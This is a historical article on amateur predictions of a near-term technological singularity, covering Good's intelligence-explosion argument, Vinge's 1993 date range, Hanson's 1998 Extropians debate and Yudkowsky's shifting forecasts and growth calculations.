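# Amateur predictions of a near-term technological singularity, 1990s to 2010s, and how they were received

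## What the singularity meant and where amateurs discussed it

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arises and, according to those who expect it, people can no longer predict what will follow. Between the early 1990s and the 2010s, a small number of independent programmers, self-taught theorists and small private laboratories predicted that the singularity, or at least a machine able to do roughly all the intellectual work a person can, was years rather than generations away, and some named a year. "Amateur" here means only that they worked outside universities and large companies, and is not a judgement of quality. Ben Goertzel, one of the best known, held a doctorate in mathematics and ran an AI company.

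The amateurs took the idea of a singularity from professional scientists, who had mostly stopped discussing it by the time the first mailing lists appeared.

### From von Neumann to Good

This use of the word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who did much of the early work on game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In one sentence, Ulam, a friend and fellow mathematician, recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, and he gives no date for the conversation, describes no mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function swings so wildly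 that it takes almost every possible value. Nobody can now tell whether von Neumann had that technical sense in mind.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned from evolution in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in getting as far as a simple animal, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage he expected an "explosive" development in science,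 far faster than any before.

He answered the objection that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement by suggesting that it could improve itself instead, for example by growing. To the objection that machines might lack motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume was less confident and added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

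Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in the form that people have quoted ever since. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

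Good's definition almost logically implies that the machine could design a better one, but whether an explosion follows depends on the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 25 per cent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet none reaches two and a half times the capability of the first. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and in the famous passage Good gives little support for this beyond the word "unquestionably". Much of the later dispute between enthusiasts and sceptics is about whether the gains would hold up.

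Good was not an amateur. The title page of the 1965 paper lists his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

### Four things called "the singularity"

By the end of the 1990s people used the word "singularity" for at least four different things, and often shifted between them in one conversation. The clearest contemporary attempt to separate them is a letter by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that aimed to build a self-improving AI, a few months later. He reposted the letter to a mailing list the following year (Yudkowsky 2001, *Re: What is the singularity?*).

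He was answering a columnist, Swaine, who had used the word for accelerating progress, in which rapid change and steeply rising processing power caused prediction to fail. Swaine's use of the word is also the closest to Ulam's sentence.

Vinge had used the word more narrowly, to mean a limit to prediction. A writer can extrapolate technology a long way but cannot work out what beings more intelligent than the writer would do. He compared this limit to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Fast progress alone does not produce such a limit. If aircraft improved rapidly for a century, the future would be strange, but people today could still imagine it.

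Another meaning of "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a curve can reach infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola N(t) = C/(T − t), with C a constant, is such a curve. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula has no finite value at date T. An exponential curve does not qualify, however steep it looks, because it has a finite value at every date. Yudkowsky wrote that he and others had "half-seriously" applied hyperbolic growth to computing. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The sum is correct, but the argument rests on the premise that the pace of research depends only on computer speed, so that factories, experiments and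 the laws of physics never slow it down.

Like Vinge, Yudkowsky defined the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the breakdown of human predictions that follows from it. He called this the true meaning of the word, which overstates his case, since a definition of this sort is a proposal about how to use the word. He was also slightly wrong to credit Vinge with the first use of "singularity" in writing about the future, because Ulam's sentence is decades older. Vinge quoted that sentence in 1993 and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

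The differences between these meanings mattered because each came with its own dates. Yudkowsky's letter lists several that were circulating. One projection compared Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2035. Another gave 2040 as the year when materials science would work at the level of single atoms. He also noted that world population fitted a hyperbola much better than an exponential, and that the hyperbola went to infinity in 2029. The 2029 date has nothing to do with intelligence, and the growth rate of world population had in fact been falling since about 1970. But all of these were graphs of the future ending in a dramatic year, and people took them for forecasts of one event. The definition at the head of this section is Yudkowsky's and Vinge's. Dates from people who used another definition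 have to be read as predictions of what that definition describes.

Even scholars have not settled on one origin for the idea. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in an online copy from 2025, defines the singularity in terms of machines that build more intelligent machines and credits Good with first formulating it, though Good himself had called it an explosion.

### AI research after the expert systems

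Professional AI researchers had good reasons to avoid discussing the singularity in the 1990s. The great hope of the 1980s had been the expert system, a program that uses facts and rules from human specialists to reach a decision, such as which medical treatment to give. According to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), nearly every major American corporation eventually had its own AI group, but by the 1990s corporations associated AI with overhype and underachievement.

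Accounts differ on what went wrong. *A brief history of AI* (Toosi et al., 2021) attributes it to companies that could not keep ambitious promises and hardware makers who could not meet the systems' specialised needs. The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account is summarised in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), put part of the blame on American government funding for AI research, which had already fallen in the 1970s, and on AI researchers themselves. In his account, expert systems were less of a failure than their reputation suggests. They succeeded in industry, but AI researchers "disowned" them for topics where there had been less progress.

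The effect on researchers is less disputed. Toosi and colleagues describe a slump, the second "AI winter", that lasted until the mid-1990s and was so harsh that researchers avoided the term "AI" and preferred labels such as "informatics" or "analytics". Research continued, however. The field turned to statistical methods and to public benchmarks, which let groups compare their programs. It also went back to neural networks and to backpropagation, the procedure by which such networks learn from their errors. But the benchmarks measured progress on defined tasks, and nobody had one for general intelligence. Someone who proposed to build a whole mind therefore had no comparable way to measure progress, and sounded like the people whose promises had just ruined the industry.

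That attitude lasted. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's report on a survey from 2012 and 2013, describes general AI as a long-term guiding idea for most of the field and a direct goal for a small minority. The minority used the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI with broad, human-like ability, as opposed to programs for single tasks.

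Goertzel told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that around 1973 he found *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, in a used bookshop in New Jersey. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades. When Goertzel later looked at academic AI, he found it "very boring" and stuck on rule-based expert systems, and he took his degrees in mathematics instead. He is not a neutral witness, since he has spent his career on an alternative to that kind of AI. Still, a reader with his interests had few university departments to go to.

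### Where the amateurs met

Amateurs met online, and their oldest venues were on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups that predates the web. The group comp.ai covered artificial intelligence in general, and comp.ai.philosophy was for arguments over whether a machine could think or understand. Academics, students and hobbyists could all post, so a person with no credentials could present a complete theory of mind to people who taught the subject.

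The Extropians list had a narrower membership and a creed. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits, and their principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". They founded their email list in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described a group centred in California, "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks", who wanted every technology as fast as possible and government out of the way. Goertzel, who was on the left, later told Shapira that these politics annoyed him but that the list was "the only place to go". The regulars he remembered included Ralph Merkle, who worked on medical nanotechnology, and Sasha Chislenko, whom Goertzel later hired. Robin Hanson was another prominent Extropian, and the British press treated him as the movement's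 chief thinker. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) described his proposal for a market in bets on ideas and his theories about uploading human minds, and portrayed the Extropians as odd but likeable.

Smarter-than-human AI was a minority interest even there. Goertzel remembers a split between people who thought that somewhat upgraded humans would stay in charge and a group, including himself and Yudkowsky, who thought human intelligence was nowhere near the physical limit. Some two decades later, he guessed that this group had been about a tenth of the list. Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, came out of that split. The name stands for "Shock Level Four" and signalled that members should be past being shocked by anything, including the idea that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above amoebas. In the 2000s Goertzel also helped to organise books, workshops and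 eventually an annual conference on AGI, which gave the subject a more academic setting.

Some on the lists saw the distance from academia as a weakness. Anders Sandberg, who posted from a university address in Stockholm, defended the transhumanists' own journal against a complaint that it was too dry. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Extropia*, answered that the scholarly form was deliberate, because peer review and correct citations would make the work academically respectable. The issue came up again two years later, when Yudkowsky complained on the Extropians list that people were still asking the same questions as in 1999 about "Friendly AI", his term for AI that stays benevolent to humans. Another member, Eugene Leitl, told him that most people outside their circle had never heard of Friendly AI.

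Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, then argued that members of the list could fairly expect each other to know its concepts, but that these would not affect the field, which had never seen them. However brilliant an idea, he wrote, it would change few minds if it stayed on a website "hidden under a self-invented terminology", and anyone who wanted the world to take notice had to publish in the academic mainstream or at least where people would read it. He also raised a technical doubt, of the kind a referee would have raised. Yudkowsky wanted everyone to distinguish supergoals (ultimate aims) from subgoals (means to them), but in some systems, such as neural networks that learn by reward, goals emerge and compete, and the distinction may not apply.

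About an hour later, Newstrom (2002) gave an example in *RE: AI:This is how we do it*. Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant and board member of the Extropians' institute, had shown Yudkowsky's material to AI experts at IBM. They had no idea what he was talking about, and most who looked just shrugged and walked away. Newstrom warned that without peer review and a common vocabulary, members would go on working alone in their "individual basements". He did not name the experts or say what they had read, so his post is an anecdote. It does describe a problem for both sides, since the professionals could not learn from the work and Yudkowsky got no usable criticism of it.

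### What a year can mean

A predicted year in a mailing-list post can mean three different things. In an invented example, a programmer called Anna writes in 1998 that human-level AI is coming in 2010.

A writer who gives the date 2010 may be forecasting when the technology will exist, whoever builds it. Or she may be giving the target date for her own project. Or she may have written a paragraph earlier that twenty programmers and ten million dollars would be enough to build it by 2010, which is a conditional claim about how hard the problem is.

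If 2010 passes without such a machine, the forecast was wrong. The project also missed its target, but we can't necessarily infer from that what Anna believed, since people set deadlines they only half expect to meet. The conditional claim was wrong if she got the money and failed, but if nobody ever funded her, it will remain untested.

A conditional claim can differ greatly from a forecast. For example, Anna might think she has an 80 per cent chance of success by 2010 with funding and a 2 per cent chance without it, and put her chance of getting the funding at 10 per cent. She could then sincerely write "2010", meaning the date she expects if funded, although her overall probability of success by then is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or just under 10 per cent.

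Good's dates were clearly forecasts. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that his machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong. Many of the amateurs' dates are harder to classify, because a founder looking for investors has an incentive to let a target sound like a forecast, and people who repeat the year tend to omit conditions such as funding.

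## Vernor Vinge's date and the 1998 email debate

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He was not an AI researcher, but his 1993 essay gave the amateurs much of their vocabulary and a range of years to argue about. He presented it that March at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Copies have circulated online since then under more than one title.

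### The argument of the essay

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes and only one had to succeed.

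Vinge thought that the interface route, which he called "intelligence amplification", was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and engineers could start from there. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended projects such as entering human-computer teams in chess tournaments and making better use of the internet, which he thought was moving fastest and might lead to the singularity first. His dates therefore cover not only AI but also a superhumanly intelligent network of people and machines.

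Vinge argued by analogy that progress would then speed up. Animals adapt slowly because natural selection has to test each adaptation on living animals. People can run through "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines running such simulations far faster than people would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent machines at shorter and shorter intervals, as Good had argued.

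Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. In his view, speed alone would not make the future unpredictable. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but suggested that it might copy and merge parts of itself, or grow and shrink to suit the problem. Human ideas of good and evil would then no longer apply, because they assume separate and unchanging minds. Science fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", and Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the weeks after the singularity.

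### The wording of the date

Vinge stated his date three times, in slightly different terms. The abstract of his essay opens, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and adds that the human era will end shortly after. In the body, he wrote that such intelligence would itself be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To keep his own date from shifting with the calendar, Vinge named the years, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

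Vinge's essay gives a range of 2005 to 2030, though some later accounts give the early bound as 2004. The late bound matters more, because the abstract's thirty years, counted from 1993, end in 2023. Anyone who quotes only the abstract therefore holds Vinge to an earlier deadline than 2030, the year he gave when he wanted to be exact, which has not yet passed. He wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the range, but he gave no probability.

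The range rests mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of the four routes depend. Vinge's best evidence was a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority of the participants believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which might make the shortfall a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to close and a factor of ten billion about 66.

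The majority's estimate, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032, very nearly Vinge's range. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. At the slow end of Moravec's estimate, hardware would not match the brain until two years after Vinge's upper bound. Vinge's dates therefore require the hardware to arrive fairly early in Moravec's range, and he gave no reason for expecting that.

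Vinge described what people would see if his prediction failed. If the pessimists about neurons were right, or the philosophers and physicists who denied that machines could think, hardware performance would start levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". If a singularity was possible, though, he thought nobody could prevent it, because each advance would bring such a great advantage that a country that banned the work would only hand that advantage to someone else.

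### Hanson's symposium

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, whom the press had already noticed as an Extropian, tried to get the idea of the singularity properly examined. People talked about it endlessly, but the talk ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one version long enough to test it. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version only. Each could write up to 1,500 words (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied to each of them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had told the list in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998) that Vinge warned his university work might make him slow or brief in replying.

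The thirteen who commented included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, the Extropian leader Max More, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Most were enthusiasts and writers. Hanson had also invited several specialists who could have tested Vinge's premises but did not comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Moravec (whose hardware estimate lay behind the dates), and two prominent academic economists, Hal Varian and Brad De Long.

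### Would posthumans be beyond understanding?

The commentators attacked Vinge's idea of an opaque wall across the future more than anything else. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans (the successors of humanity) to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. He argued that one mind can grasp the general nature of another if it can handle abstractions and knows enough about minds, and that people do well enough on both counts. No single person understands everything a large organisation does, but groups of people manage to.

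Damien Sullivan, who posted from a Caltech address, made the same point using computers as an example. A computer with a large memory can do things that one with a tiny memory cannot, but both are computers, and the gap between them is nothing like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch. He saw no evidence for minds that people could not understand, given enough time. Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics and the mathematics of computation would limit a superintelligence too. It could not send signals faster than light, for example, and mathematicians have proved that some problems have no efficient solution. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably have whatever values its makers gave it, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about it.

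Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity. He quoted Sandberg's remark that the word closed off inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and retreated to what he called a mild form of the claim: that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious mind was not much deeper than a person's but which drew on an enormous unconscious, so that it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good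 intuition. He did not rebuke his fans, and said that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that if the change came slowly, engaging in it would be "a matter of life and death".

Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. The critics made the stronger case in this exchange, but their argument shows only that people could understand a superintelligence if somebody explained it and gave them time. Sullivan himself acknowledged that beings who thought a thousand times faster might simply overwhelm humanity.

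Benford argued that real processes always contain some "resistive term" that keeps them from becoming infinite, and Peter McCluskey wanted to rename the singularity "the transcendence". Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said that the word's false suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. He still kept the word, because he had meant a comparison with physics, not mathematics.

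### Would the change be sudden?

After addressing unknowability, Hanson called timing the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he argued, would grant that our descendants might, given a billion years, build superhuman machines and a world that is hard to imagine now. But Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformed world within a few years after that.

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He did not see why superintelligence should follow at once. Human cognitive scientists, he argued, had not managed to raise human intelligence. A fast machine would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If a superintelligence did appear suddenly, it would need money and the cooperation of slower people, firms and institutions before it could change much. More noted that businesses had used computers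 for decades before anyone saw a clear effect on productivity.

On this point Vinge mostly repeated himself. He referred More to his answer to Bostrom, which restated his 1993 analogy that natural selection is slow, human imagination is faster, and machine simulation would be faster still. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and tested it against history. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the next century computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress hardly rose. If Hanson read Vinge correctly, the evidence from both periods goes against Vinge.

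The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference, and that in a few decades they would supply most of it. Hanson replied that even if computing power were what mattered, and it kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would then double about every two years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but he was not sure it was as fast as Vinge meant. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) argued that the world economy has a slow mode of growth and a fast one, and that on past trends it might enter the fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

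On 16 September Vinge sent the list a ranking of scenarios by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff (a sudden jump to superintelligence) arising from many small connected systems. He ranked no singularity at all second, ahead of intelligence amplification, because people would fail to manage the complexity of large software. He called betting on such things "really foolish". He gave no further argument for a fast change, and said he hoped for a slow one, which he called "ever so much safer".

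Hanson gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle". He now thought that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions about when and how fast this would happen. Some days earlier, Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his claims with a coherent analysis, if Vinge could not or would not flesh them out.

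That judgement is a little hard on Vinge, who had never claimed to have more than analogies. But anyone who kept citing him after September 1998 as support for a sudden change was relying on an intuition.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

By the second week, Yudkowsky seemed to Hanson to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, which he was happy to do in Vinge's place. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check. He thought people could debate only a particular design, such as his own "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than a person but could redesign itself until it surpassed people. Otherwise, he thought, they would just trade analogies, and nobody could win. When Hanson objected that he had asked about Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", which he believed Vinge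 had noticed rather than invented.

Hanson had stated his main objection in his first comment on Vinge: a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so further improvements get harder. People who expect an explosion assume that the task stays equally hard, so that an engineer who makes himself one per cent smarter can use the extra intelligence to do it again, faster. Teachers, too, start with the most valuable ideas, and the gains from schooling eventually fall off. Factory workers improve more and more slowly. Engineers had had better computers every year for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design problems had become harder at the same time.

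After the two weeks ended, Hanson turned the objection into a small model, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. In the model, an AI has a list of ideas for optimising itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it evaluates and implements ideas faster, but it has already used up the most promising ones.

Suppose, using Hanson's figure, that each improvement makes the AI 10 per cent faster, and that the first takes a month. If every later improvement requires the same amount of work, each takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before, and the sum 1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … comes to 11. The AI would get through any number of improvements within eleven months, which is an explosion. If the work required rises by 10 per cent each time, it cancels the gain in speed, so improvements keep arriving once a month and the AI's ability grows exponentially. If the work rises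 by 20 per cent each time, every improvement takes about 9 per cent longer than the last, and the AI's ability grows roughly in a straight line. In this model, the disagreement over an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

Hanson's examples suggest that improvements get harder quickly enough to prevent an explosion, but they all come from human learners and industries. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program to behave differently, because he thought a few big insights had produced most of the progress in AI. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights were enough, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that was plainly untrue, he argued, AI must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky responded with another analogy, citing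 a new genetics paper that questioned whether evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations.

Yudkowsky did give ground on his best-known illustration, in which computers speed up their own design and so double in speed at ever shorter intervals. Hanson had called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. But he objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a description of a plausible situation. He still thought that nanotechnology, quantum computing and better minds, as opposed to faster ones, would each cause a sharp jump. He was delighted by the argument that the easiest improvements come first: "Now _that's_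 the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson pointed out that he had made that argument at the start.

### A friendly audience

Hanson and More publicly rejected the most exciting part of the idea, though both were leading Extropians. Vinge said he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment that the singularity was both good and inevitable, and added that this combination had driven many successful ideologies whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky posted a parody in biblical English in which the singularity reveals itself to each expert in the terms of that expert's field. He included himself among the targets.

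But hardly anyone challenged the dates. Vinge remarked that the most frequent objection in his earlier conversations had been that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. It hardly came up among the thirteen, so he raised it himself. Writing as if it were 2050 and no singularity had happened, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in programs. He offered this as an explanation that people in 2050 might find obvious, without claiming that it was true.

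Alexander Chislenko came closest to attacking the date when he disputed the habit of extending trends. He said enthusiasts had plotted population and then energy use, both of which had slowed down. They had then looked to expansion into space and, before that could slow down, to computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Giving a program with the intelligence of a small insect a million times more memory and speed, he argued, would produce "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge accepted that people fix on whatever is about to peak, but replied that computing power deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. That connection is a reason to watch the hardware trend, but not a basis for predicting a date from it.

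Yudkowsky adopted Vinge's range as his own guess, and Hanson mostly disputed what would happen after the machines arrived. The enthusiasts therefore examined the consequences of the forecast far more critically than the forecast itself, and the AI researchers who might have challenged it had stayed away.

Yudkowsky's long web page *Singularity Analysis* began as a response to objections raised in the debate. Hanson himself moved towards the idea of sudden growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described history as a series of jumps in the growth rate and suggested that another might be near. Econlib (2008) quoted his estimates that growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times, and that an economy that doubles in about 15 years might soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months instead, but either range would count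 as sudden.

*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the thirteen contributors, including the novelist Damien Broderick but not Yudkowsky. Broderick wrote that a number of scientists expected Vinge's singularity "Around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020".

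## Eliezer Yudkowsky's changing date, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky soon dropped Vinge's range of years. Over the next few years, people on the Extropians list repeatedly asked him for a date, and he answered. Those archived answers are the fullest record of an amateur changing his predicted date, which moved earlier over time. One reader of his early essays remembered the date as 2035, but by January 2002 Yudkowsky thought the singularity would most likely come between 2008 and 2015.

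### The four-year sum

Yudkowsky was about seventeen when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. It opens with a calculation in which AIs take over research on computers, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, and the intervals add up to four years. Yudkowsky measured research in "subjective" years, or years as the researchers experience them, so a program that runs twice as fast gets through two in one calendar year. The blogger Papworth (2005) quotes the passage in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

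The first n doublings together take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. After ten doublings, 3.996 years have passed and the AIs run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start. The remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into the next day and a half. The total is always twice the first interval, so if the first doubling takes eighteen months, the other common figure for chips, the total is three years instead of four. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the same argument in 1985.

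The sum starts when AIs reach human equivalence, a date that has to be estimated separately. In Papworth's copy, Yudkowsky compares computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power and finds that they match in 2021, adding that he would "like to do it sooner". If human-equivalent AIs arrived as soon as the hardware did, the sum would end in 2025. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a revision from five years after he wrote the essay, so the 1996 text may have given a different year.

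The calculation assumes that factories, experiments and the laws of physics never slow the research down. It also assumes that the AIs are exactly as good at chip research as the people they replace, and that each doubling takes as much thought as the one before.

If a tenth of the original two years is spent building factories and waiting for test results, and faster minds cannot shorten this part, the doublings take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Computing speed would eventually grow about 32-fold a year, but it would never become infinite.

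If each doubling instead needs 50% more thought than the last, the intervals shrink by only a quarter each time, and the total rises from four years to eight. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and computers keep doubling in speed every two years, as before. Both cases build Hanson's objection, that engineers make the easiest improvements first, into the calculation.

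Yudkowsky's calculation met resistance on the Extropians list within the year. He had written there that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, rejected the calculation's opening premise because he thought computers were already close to saturation. He said memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected one more jump from parallel machines before chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light and had to wait for nanotechnology. He put a current PC at about 100 neurons running in real time. He also complained that his old home computer had started in about a second, while his new one needed a long series of commands before he could begin to work. Leitl was wrong about the timing, since chips kept improving for years, but he had noticed that faster chips do not necessarily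 make computers more useful.

In a September 1998 message, Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that the sum was only an illustration and listed some of its unjustified assumptions: that doubling continues for ever and that AIs have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He now called it a "least-case argument", meant to show that once technology can improve intelligence, the human past is no longer a guide. This claim is more modest, but the factory example shows that progress can feed on itself and still only settle into faster exponential growth.

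Later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had computers from years in the future, and expected "not all that much". Chips might double every seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. This is weaker evidence against the sum than it looks, since Intel's engineers only use computers and the AIs in the sum run on them. Still, it means the history of chips can't serve as an example of the feedback in the sum.

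Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* replaced the question of chip speed with one about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more an AI improves by applying its improved intelligence to itself. He gave the journalist Horgan a simple version in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. An improvement of size δ lets the AI find another of size kδ, then another of size k²δ. If k stays below 1, the gains add up to δ/(1 − k) and the process fizzles out. If k stays above 1 for long enough, there is an explosion. In 1996 Yudkowsky was adding up ever shorter periods of time, so a finite total meant an explosion, but in the later version he was adding up gains in ability, so a finite total means that the AI stops improving. He also told Horgan that AI "can't be timed by a graph", abandoning the method behind the 2021 date.

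### Seed AI and the race against nanotechnology

By 1999 Yudkowsky was planning how to bring about the singularity as well as predicting it. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he set out how to build a seed AI, his proposed self-improving program. He thought it would need a huge amount of original programming, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles would work if somebody added enough hardware or knowledge.

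Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. He thought that it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI was the best candidate for bringing about the singularity, so AI had to come first. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which criticizes him, quotes a 1999 passage in which he pointed to machines that could already place single atoms and guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". According to Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, was giving a ballpark figure of 2013.

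Yudkowsky's plan set a target of building a seed AI by 2010, with 2005 "being preferable". He wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not the most likely date. He thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly.

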